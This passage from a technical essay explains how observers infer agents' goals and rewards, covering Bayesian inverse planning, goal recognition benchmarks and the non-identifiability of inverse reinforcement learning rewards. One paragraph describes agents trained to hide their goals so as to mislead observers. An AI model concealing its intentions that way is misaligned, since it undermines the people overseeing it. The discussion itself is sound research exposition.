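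The two purposes call for different conclusions in an example from Cano Córdoba's thesis. A car misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80 km/h and accelerates to 80. Its behaviour counts as evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this result, arguing that the danger to other road users is the same and the fault is systematic. That is a reasonable basis for liability, but an engineer who took the result literally would look for the fault in the car's goals rather than in how it reads signs.

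## A figure moving through a maze: which destination is it heading for?

The test in the collision case measures how hard the driver works towards one suspected outcome. When an observer has several possible goals in mind, *inverse planning* compares them by predicting how the agent would behave if it had each one, then finding which prediction best fits what the agent did. Computer scientists call the general task *goal recognition*.

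Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer one another's goals in much the same way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien moving towards a goal. The letter A was in the top right corner, B was in the bottom right, and C changed position between trials. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap that the dot could pass through. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each letter was to be the destination.

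When the wall was solid, participants rated A and B about equally likely while the dot was going round it, because the shortest routes to both letters go that way. Participants thought B much less likely after the same movements if the wall had a gap, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut. Not taking the shortcut is evidence about the dot's goal, as not moving is for the traffic-light agent on red.

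### From a list of goals to probabilities

The observer first lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, P(g). For each goal, the observer then models the maze as an MDP in which every move carries a penalty until the dot arrives. Baker and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a straight move or staying put, and √2 for a diagonal move. The value of a move, Q_g(s, a), is minus the smallest total penalty of any route to g that starts with that move.

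An agent that always took the cheapest route would be easy to model, but a single wrong step would then rule out its true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore use a *softmax policy*, which takes better actions more often but not always:

π_g(a|s) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The sum covers every action a′ available in s. β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. If the agent has two possible moves and one leads to a route one step shorter, it takes that move 88% of the time when β is 2, but only 62% when β is 0.5.

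Finally, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the observed steps and applies Bayes' rule:

P(g|path) = P(g) × Π π_g(a_t|s_t) / P(path)

P(path) is the sum of the numerators for all the listed goals, so the results add up to 1. Suppose that A and B are the only candidates and are equally likely at the start:

| Observed step | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability of A afterwards |
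|---|---|---|---|
| East, towards the wall | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| North-east, just past the wall | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| North-east again | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The probability in the second row is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. The first step leaves the observer's probability at 0.50, and so would twenty more steps like it.

### Which states are informative

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. A move with a probability of 0.10 under A and 0.01 under B would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.91, even though the dot would rarely make that move with either goal.

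This is a serious problem for inferring goals from the states in which an action is most probable. If the dot is heading for A, it goes east most reliably as it approaches the wall, but it would also go east there if it were heading for B. The states just past the wall are more informative, even though the dot's behaviour there is less predictable. Likewise, the delivery robot's turn at the corner was uninformative because it would have turned west with or without a penalty for entering the human zone.

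A highly probable action can still be good evidence of a goal if it would be improbable under the other goals. But a policy graph gives only the agent's actual probabilities, so the observer also has to work out what the agent would have done with a different goal.

*Critical decision points* are states where this comparison is most useful. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) defines them as states where policies for different goals disagree by more than a chosen threshold. A state where two routes lead to the same goal doesn't qualify unless the choice of route also helps distinguish that goal from others.

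*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) measures how informative actions are by the *mutual information* between action and goal, which is how much seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the goal on average. If the dot has only two possible moves just past the wall, the figures above give 0.19 bits there and 0 on the approach, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally likely goals. The paper trains an agent to signal its goal by adding this quantity to its reward, or to hide its goal by subtracting it. An agent that acts to signal or hide its goal could therefore mislead an observer who assumes it is indifferent to being watched.

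Sometimes an agent acts for a long time without revealing its goal, even though it isn't trying to hide it. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure this with *worst-case distinctiveness*, the greatest distance an agent can travel along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. They also look for changes to the environment that would make agents reveal their goals sooner. Opening a gap in the maze wall does this, because the best routes to A and B then separate much earlier.

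Cars on a roundabout follow the same arc until they leave it, so an observer should remain unsure of their exit for most of the way. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) tested several methods on recordings of real roundabouts. A neural network trained to predict the exit was at least 92% confident in a wrong one at 48% of moments. Their own method, WoRD, made such errors at 14% of moments. A model trained on recorded journeys generates plausible routes to each exit, and WoRD then weights the exits by how well these routes fit the car's movements so far.

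An agent that wants to be understood may have to act less predictably. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if it helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to infer it. Their experiments supported their prediction that the two can conflict. For example, a robot reaching for the right-hand of two cups might swing its arm wide to the right, which is less probable than reaching directly but makes the choice of cup clear sooner.

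### What people assume about the dot

Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements with three versions of inverse planning and a simpler rule that considers only the dot's latest move. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

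| Assumption about the dot | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading wherever it last moved | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because their predictions were similar in most trials. The predictions differed when the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap in it, then made moves that suited A and B equally. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered that the dot hadn't used the gap, but the simple rule gave A and B equal probabilities. If the dot then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

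The second experiment was harder for the fixed-goal and subgoal models, which have to give the same final goal for every moment of a path. People's answers varied along the path, as if they thought the dot had changed its mind. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they stated that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal when the dot made a large detour, and more strongly when it passed through the same square from several starting points. A long enough series of subgoals could explain any path, so the model uses its prior to limit them. Suppose the prior chance of a subgoal is 60%, spread evenly over the grid's 136 squares. Each possible subgoal then starts at 0.44%, while "no subgoal" starts at 40%, about 90 times higher. One detour that is ten times more probable with a particular subgoal isn't enough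 to overcome this difference, but two such detours through the same square are. In the kitchen, by contrast, adding another desire carried no penalty.

These correlations show that the models approximate how people reason, but not that people's conclusions are correct. The dots had no goals, because the researchers drew their paths. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extends these experiments to people building structures from blocks. Participants saw one action and judged which of two structures the builder intended. Predictions from the paper's model correlated with their judgements at 0.88, which again measures agreement with observers.

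### Learning how an agent pursues each goal

People often depart from the best route in regular ways, but the softmax policy treats every departure as random error. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but she prefers the one that goes north first, through a park. If she sets off east, a planner that considers only distance assigns the two destinations equal probability. If she starts east on 5% of her trips to the shop and 90% of her trips to work, an observer who knew this would give work a probability of 0.9/0.95, or about 95%.

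GRAIL learns such habits from recordings by training one policy for each candidate goal on journeys made towards that goal. The simplest of its three versions copies the recorded actions directly. Another trains a policy until a second network can't reliably distinguish its behaviour from the recordings, and the third also infers a reward function. To identify the goal of a new journey, GRAIL compares each policy's actions with the observed ones and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. Steps on which all the policies agree add the same amount to every policy's average, so they don't affect the choice.

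Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid with two, four or six goals. Their baseline, GRAQL, learns the value of each action for each goal by trial and error, then compares the observed actions with the softmax policies based on those values. The scores are F₁ scores, which combine how often the method is right when it names a goal with the share of journeys to each goal that it identifies correctly. A perfect score is 1.

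| Behaviour | Goals | Share of journey seen | GRAQL | Best GRAIL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, with a fixed preference | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns before each action | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Unnecessary turns before each action | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Unnecessary turns before each action | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest routes | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
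| Shortest routes | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so any method that had seen the recordings could identify the goal from the first move. The results with six goals are better evidence, although choosing the best of three versions after the test favours GRAIL. With two goals, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In a separate test, a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets, and the methods saw only 2% of each movement. When the movements were noisy, GRAIL scored up to about 0.4 higher than a different baseline that had learned by trial and error.

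GRAIL's advantage depends on having recordings with known goals. The grid tests used only seven training journeys per goal, but someone still had to know where each one was going. That requirement is reasonable for a commuter whose past destinations are on record. For a machine whose goals nobody knows, the observer would need recordings of a similar machine with known goals, and would have to assume that the two pursue a given goal in the same way.

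Its scores also aren't probabilities, so an observer can use them to pick the best-fitting goal but not to judge how confident to be in that choice. Elhadad and colleagues suggest calibrated probabilities as a future improvement.

### When the true goal is not on the list

All these methods choose from a list of candidate goals. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of the task "bakes in" the assumption that one of these goals explains the observations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) and GRAIL make the same assumption.

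Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so they don't show whether the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose a path of 13 steps has a probability of one in a million under A and one in a billion under B. The observer would be 99.9% confident in A, although A explains the path badly. If A explained the path well, giving each step a probability of 0.95, the whole path would have a probability of about one half.

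Anschel and Keren tested this directly in a simple simulated world with two goals. They removed the agent's true goal from the list and left the other goal and two places away from its path. Over 200 runs, they recorded each method's confidence in its first choice, which was always wrong:

| Method | Average confidence at the end | Runs with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OWR, which tracks one predicted path per goal | 1.00 | 100% |
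| A rule using distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter, which tracks many possible paths | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |

WoRD almost never reached 90%, but its average confidence in a wrong goal was still 80%. An observer with no idea which of the three goals was right would give each 33%.

One remedy is to infer β along with the goal. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person shows a robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from someone's body, but keeping that distance isn't on the robot's list of possible aims. The robot's belief spreads over all the listed aims and favours low values of β, which indicates that none of those aims explains the movement well.

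The same thing happened to the fixed-goal model in the maze. It could explain detours only as errors, so it matched people's judgements best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model. A low β may therefore mean either that the list is missing a goal or that the agent is bad at pursuing a goal on the list.

Another remedy is to generate candidate goals while watching the agent. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities. Their model proposes words that would complete a partly built stack, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the builder's moves irrational. After the builder puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink"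 is a natural guess, but it becomes unlikely if the builder then puts "t" on top of "p", because the "t" would have to come off again before the "p" could be used.

This model's guesses overlapped with people's by 33–36%, compared with 31% for a model that considered every possible word and 30–32% for one that only completed partial words. The differences are small, but the model came closest to people when it kept just two guesses at a time. Like people, it could also stick with a wrong word that the first few moves had suggested. It still relies on a dictionary, so it would guess words even if the builder were sorting the blocks by colour.

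The observer also can't solve this by considering every possible goal. The traffic-light agent's true reward gives a left move on yellow a probability of 1/4, while the rival hypothesis that it also wants to go left there gives the move a probability of almost 1. Each left move on yellow therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by about 4, and ten of them multiply the odds by about a million. Inverse planning will then mistake the habit for a goal unless the observer's prior odds against that goal exceed about a million to one.

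## A walker on a grid: recovering a reward function from a policy

Inverse planning chooses from a list of goals, whereas in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) the observer searches through all the reward functions an agent might have and keeps those that would explain its policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the cost function that a controller is minimising. Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the version that is standard in computer science in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines rewards that would make them behave well. They also expected a reward function to describe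 behaviour more compactly than a policy does, as when "get to the exit" replaces an arrow for every square of a grid.

### Rewards that fit a walk

A walker moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. At each step it chooses left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall is in the way. An observer sees it choose right in every cell, including cell 3, where the wall stops it from moving.

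Suppose for now that the reward depends only on which cell the walker is in, and call the three rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃. Suppose also that the walker counts a reward as worth half as much for each step it has to wait. This is a *discount factor*, γ, of 0.5. The value of a cell is its own reward plus γ times the value of the next cell:

V₃ = R₃ + 0.5V₃ = 2R₃

V₂ = R₂ + 0.5V₃ = R₂ + R₃

V₁ = R₁ + 0.5V₂ = R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃

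Going right is optimal if it always leads to a cell at least as valuable as the one on the left. In cell 1 this means V₂ ≥ V₁, in cell 2 it means V₃ ≥ V₁, and in cell 3 it means V₃ ≥ V₂. In terms of the rewards:

- Cell 1: R₂ + R₃ ≥ 2R₁
- Cell 2: 3R₃ ≥ 2R₁ + R₂
- Cell 3: R₃ ≥ R₂

For any finite MDP, Ng and Russell's condition is

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

where a* is the observed action in each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R is the list of values. Many rewards satisfy it in the corridor:

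| R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | What the walker would seem to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | To be in cell 3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | To stay out of cell 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | To be in cell 1, but cell 3 even more |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | To be anywhere |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The all-zero reward always passes, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Under this reward, going left is as good as going right, so every policy is optimal and the reward doesn't explain why the walker goes right. The first two rows are a more serious problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the same ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

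Some behaviour fits only a reward that is the same in every state. If a corridor has two cells and the walker paces between them when it could have stayed in either, each cell must be at least as valuable as the other, so the two rewards must be equal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, deal with a similar case, a "greedy snake" that chases a reward which reappears elsewhere each time the snake collects it. The snake's behaviour is inconsistent over the whole record, so they split the record at the moments when the reward moved, which they assume the observer knows, and infer a separate reward for each stretch.

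To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell proposed a margin rule. It favours rewards that make the observed action better than the next best one by as much as possible, added up over all states. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, so that most states end up with a reward of zero. In the corridor the total margin is 3R₃ − R₂ − 2R₁. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ:

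| λ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer's choice of λ now determines whether the walker appears to dislike cell 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend a value just below the one at which all the rewards become zero, because it gives the simplest explanation. They tested this rule on a 16×16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated rewards score about 0. The best policy under the recovered rewards matched the original in 94% of cells. Since the inequalities guarantee that the original policy is also optimal under them, the other 6% are presumably cells where two or more actions are equally good.

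### A walker that sometimes turns back

These inequalities use only which action the agent prefers, and they assume that it always takes that action. Real agents vary their choices, and how often they do so is evidence about their goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a further objection from 2010, that margin methods require the observed behaviour to outperform every alternative by a fixed amount.

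*Maximum-entropy IRL* assumes a softmax policy like the one in the maze. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices, so it keeps some variety in what it does. With the *temperature*, which is 1/β, set to 1, three equations describe it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equations*. The first sums over the possible next states and the second over the actions. An ordinary Bellman equation would set V(s) to the largest Q. The soft value is always higher, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

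Suppose the walker earns 2 for every step that ends in cell 3, including steps where it pushes against the wall there, and nothing otherwise. Starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly gives these values:

| Cell | Value | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 0.88 |

IRL reverses this calculation. The observer guesses a reward, works out the policy it implies, compares that policy with the recorded behavior and adjusts the guess. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) gives the direction of the adjustment: the total of each feature along the observed routes minus the total the model predicts. Suppose a walker repeatedly chooses between a grassy cell and a paved one, and picks grass 80% of the time. With a weight of 0 on grass, the model predicts 50%, so the difference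 is 0.3 and the observer raises the weight. When the weight reaches 1.39, the model predicts 80% and the adjustment stops.

Economists arrived at the same equations independently. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, a person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random element that only that person can see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if this element follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the two models predict the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from a record of the walker's moves whether it turns back because it likes variety or because it had a passing reason each time.

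*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, applies Bayes' rule to reward functions, as inverse planning does to listed goals. It gives each reward function a probability instead of choosing one, which represents the ambiguity more accurately but doesn't remove it. If two reward functions imply the same policy, observing more steps won't change their relative probabilities.

### Where an action is most probable

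Taking the logarithm of the last of the three equations gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's probability depends on how far its value exceeds that of the alternatives in the same state. Its value on its own makes no difference. Two choices that end after one step, so that Q is just the reward, show how misleading this can be:

| Choice | Reward for "take" | Reward for "leave" | Q − V for "take" | Probability of "take" |
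|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9.9 | −0.644 | 0.525 |
| Y | 1 | −5 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

An observer who looks for the state in which "take" is most probable will pick Y, although the agent gets ten times as much reward for taking in X. The agent takes so reliably in Y because leaving is penalized. It might well prefer never to face Y. Adding 1,000 to both rewards in X would not change how the agent behaves there.

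An action's probability also depends on the number of alternatives. An action that is one point better than its only alternative has a probability of 0.73, but one that is one point better than each of ten alternatives has a probability of 0.21, even though it is still the agent's most frequent action in that state.

The corridor shows the effect with one simple goal. The walker goes right more reliably from cell 2 than from cell 3, even though going right earns 2 from both and cell 3 is more valuable. This is because a step left from cell 2 puts the walker two steps away from its next reward, while a step left from cell 3 puts it only one step away. A list of the states in which an action is most probable therefore ranks them by how much worse it would be to do something else. The difference can be large because the action leads to something good, because the alternatives lead to something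 bad, or because the mistake would take a long time to undo.

### A second reward for the same policy

The observer can estimate Q(s, a) − V(s) for every action by counting how often the walker takes it in each cell. These counts don't determine V(s), because we can raise or lower the value of each cell separately and adjust the rewards so that the policy stays the same.

Give each state any number φ(s), called a *potential*, and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is *potential-based shaping*. If the new values are V′(s) = V(s) − φ(s), then for a move with a certain outcome

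Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) − φ(s)

The Q-value of every action in a state s falls by the same amount, φ(s), so the softmax probabilities stay the same. This also lowers V(s) by φ(s), so the new V satisfies the soft Bellman equations. If outcomes are uncertain, the same argument works with averages over s′.

In the corridor, potentials of −4, 4 and 4 for cells 1, 2 and 3 turn the original reward into one that seems to prize the opposite end:

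| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Stay in cell 3 | 2 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the walker earns points only in cell 1 and gets nothing in cell 3. The values of the three cells are now 6.44, 0.18 and 0.25, but the walker still goes right with probabilities of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.88. It can't exploit the 6 points by pacing back and forth, because leaving cell 1 and coming back earns 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3, the same as staying there for two steps (2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3).

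The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is the only kind of ambiguity in their choice models, and Cao and colleagues proved it for entropy-regularised MDPs. With the transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature fixed, two rewards give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Cao and colleagues also give a recipe for all the rewards that fit. Choose any values v(s) at all, and exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

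r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The observer therefore has one free choice per state. The corridor has six rewards, one for each action in each cell, but the policy has only three independent probabilities. On a 16×16 grid with five actions, there are 1,280 rewards and 1,024 independent probabilities, so 256 numbers remain undetermined however long the observer watches.

Setting every v(s) to zero gives r(s, a) = log π(a|s). The reward for each move is then the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.05 for going right from cell 2 and −2.96 for going left. A walker with this reward makes each move for its own sake, regardless of where it ends up. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent of this kind. This explanation fits any softmax policy, including a pure habit.

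At the traffic light, the inferred reward would differ from the one used in training even without the shaping ambiguity. All the moves on yellow lead to the same future, so the shaping terms cancel, and every reward function that fits the policy gives a higher reward for going left on yellow than for the other moves.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

Econometricians usually settle the question by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a well-known study by John Rust, the choice was whether to replace a bus engine, and the cost of a new engine was part of the model from the start. Suppose the observer of the corridor knows that going left never earns anything. For that action, log π(left|s) = γV(s′) − V(s), which gives an equation for the values alone:

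V₁ = 0.5V₁ + 1.22, so V₁ = 2.44

V₂ = 0.5V₁ + 2.96 = 4.18

V₃ = 0.5V₂ + 2.16 = 4.25

The values 1.22, 2.96 and 2.16 are minus the logarithms of the probabilities of going left. Putting them into the recipe gives rewards of 0, 2 and 2 for going right from cells 1, 2 and 3, exactly as in the original reward function. A policy graph would contain all the probabilities needed for this calculation, but the observer has to supply the discount factor, the temperature and the known reward.

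Some reward of this form fits any softmax policy, so Kang calls the assumption a normalisation instead of a restriction. For the same reason, no behaviour can show the assumption to be wrong. If going left from cell 2 actually has a reward of −1, an observer who sets that reward to zero will recover the wrong rewards for going right in all three cells (−0.5, 2.75 and 2.25).

Another remedy is to watch the agent under different conditions. Suppose the walk will end after the next step, so the walker considers only immediate rewards. In cell 1, a walker with the original reward earns nothing either way and goes right half the time. A walker with the shaped reward earns 6 for going right and 2 for staying, so it goes right 98% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, normally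 determines the reward up to an added constant. A deadline can do the same if the observer knows what the agent earns at the end. For a walker starting in cell 1, walks of three steps are enough.

A second environment helps only if it is sufficiently different from the first. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the observer can't rule out a reward if shaping the true reward produces that same reward in both environments, even when the shaping differs between them. For example, if a grid is coloured like a chessboard and the walker must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it will be on black every second step whatever it does, so a bonus for standing on black can't affect its choices. New walls or a different discount factor would not reveal the bonus, as long as every move still changes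 the colour.

When two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the recovered rewards. This would happen with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51, even though they would determine the corridor's rewards in theory. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to several experts who share a reward but act in different environments.

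The observer can also assume that the reward depends only on which cell the walker is in. The rewards of this form that fit the walker's behavior in the corridor give 4 more in cell 3 than in the other two cells. This is the original reward counted one step later, since 4 points on the next step are worth 2 now. Unlike the assumption of a known action, this one can be refuted. It requires the log odds of going right in the middle cell to be the sum of the log odds in the other two. The log odds in the three cells are 0.87, 2.90 and 2.03, so the requirement is met. If it weren't, the reward would have to depend on something besides the walker's location.

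*Adversarial IRL*, proposed by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2017, relies on the same restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from an imitator's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward for the current state and a shaping term. Kang shows that the split recovers the true reward if the reward depends only on the state, each move has only one possible outcome, enough states share neighbours, and training converges exactly. The proof fails if any of these conditions is not met. On the chessboard, black and white squares never share a neighbour, so the method could not detect the bonus.

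Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each moment has its own potentials. They look either for the reward that changes least often or for one built from the fewest features, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds the first exactly. Such rules recover the agent's true reward only if it is simple in the same way. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more modest. It uses least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit, which at least makes clear which reward the method is estimating.

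Even then, two ambiguities remain. Doubling every reward along with the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so the inferred scale of the rewards is only as accurate as the assumed temperature. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the policy unchanged in an endless walk, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that this depends on the agent having no control over how long an episode lasts. If the walk ended at an exit, an extra point per step would give the walker a reason to delay reaching it.

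Other kinds of data also have limits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. They work out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, including comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

### Predictions after a change

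The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. All the rewards that fit imply the same policy in the observed environment, so we can use any of them to predict what the walker does next or to train a robot to copy it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) aim to imitate an expert in this way in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that does almost as well as the expert when measured by that reward, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

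Shaping also doesn't change how two routes compare if they have the same first cell, last cell and number of steps. Over T steps, the shaping terms cancel except at the ends, so they add γᵀφ(last cell) − φ(first cell) to the discounted reward of both routes.

You can't tell from the policy which starting cells the walker prefers. Suppose it can choose its starting cell at no cost, using the same softmax rule. It would choose cell 1 about 8% of the time with the original reward and 99.6% of the time with the shaped reward. Both rewards produce the same policy in the corridor, so even years of watching the walker there would give an observer no evidence about which to expect. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent is trying to bring about, because that depends on which situations it would rather be in.

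Changes to the environment can also make an observer's predictions wrong. Suppose someone locks a door between cells 1 and 2, so that the walker in cell 1 stays there whichever way it tries to go. Under the original reward, neither action earns anything, so the walker should try to go right half the time. An observer who had stored the shaped reward as a number for each action would still assign 6 points to going right, and would predict that the walker tries to go right 98% of the time.

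The error comes from storing the reward by action. The shaping term for going right was calculated for a walker that reaches cell 2. If the observer recalculated it for the new outcome, both actions would earn 2 and the prediction would be right. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, but the proof requires the term to be calculated from the actual transitions. To recalculate it, the observer must know which part of the reward is shaping, and can't learn this from the policy.

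Cao and colleagues compare the problem to an argument in economics. Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old decisions may fail when used to evaluate a reform. Predicting decisions under the new policy requires knowing what people want.

Even so, the observer may not need to determine the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if the transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. It also notes that IRL has successfully predicted trajectories and guided self-driving cars in new conditions. Engineers often build such rewards from a few features, such as the distance to other cars, which probably rules out most of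 the misleading alternatives.

A feature missing from the model can still make the prediction wrong. If the door had been locked all along and only the walker knew it, the observer would see that the walker never headed for the cells beyond the door and would give those cells a low reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes this as the reward absorbing the agent's beliefs and constraints. If someone then unlocked the door, the walker might go straight through, contrary to the observer's prediction.

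### How many walks an observer needs

The recipe uses logarithms of probabilities, so the rarest actions have the largest influence on the errors. In 100 visits to cell 2, the walker should go left about five times. If by chance it goes left only three times, and the observer knows all the other probabilities exactly, the method that assumes zero reward for going left gives −0.27, 2.44 and 2.14 for going right instead of 0, 2 and 2. Going left two fewer times is enough to make the walker seem to dislike leaving cell 1. A policy graph that keeps only the most probable action in each state would discard the frequencies of the rarer actions.

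In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) calculated how many samples are enough to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal, when the agent always takes the best action and the observer must estimate the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, this number grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², where β here is the smallest margin by which the observed action beats an alternative. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples, and if the agent is indifferent between two actions, no finite number gives a guarantee.

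In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied softmax agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that the squared error in the weights and the mismatch between predicted and actual trajectories both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier bounds on the mismatch fell as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduced them only tenfold. They also showed that when outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

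However, the guarantee measures error in the weights by how much each combination of weights affects behaviour. A combination that only adds a shaping term has no effect, so the estimate can be completely wrong about it and still satisfy the guarantee. More data makes the observer more certain about which rewards fit the behaviour, but does not make the set of those rewards any smaller.

The guarantee also holds when the agent doesn't follow the softmax rule, as people often don't. The method then converges just as fast to the reward whose softmax policy comes closest to the recorded behaviour, though the agent may not want what that reward describes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. It keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount,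 and shows that linear inequalities still describe this set. The observer has to choose those amounts, and larger ones leave more rewards in the set.

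## A diner who ends up at the doughnut shop: goals or mistakes?

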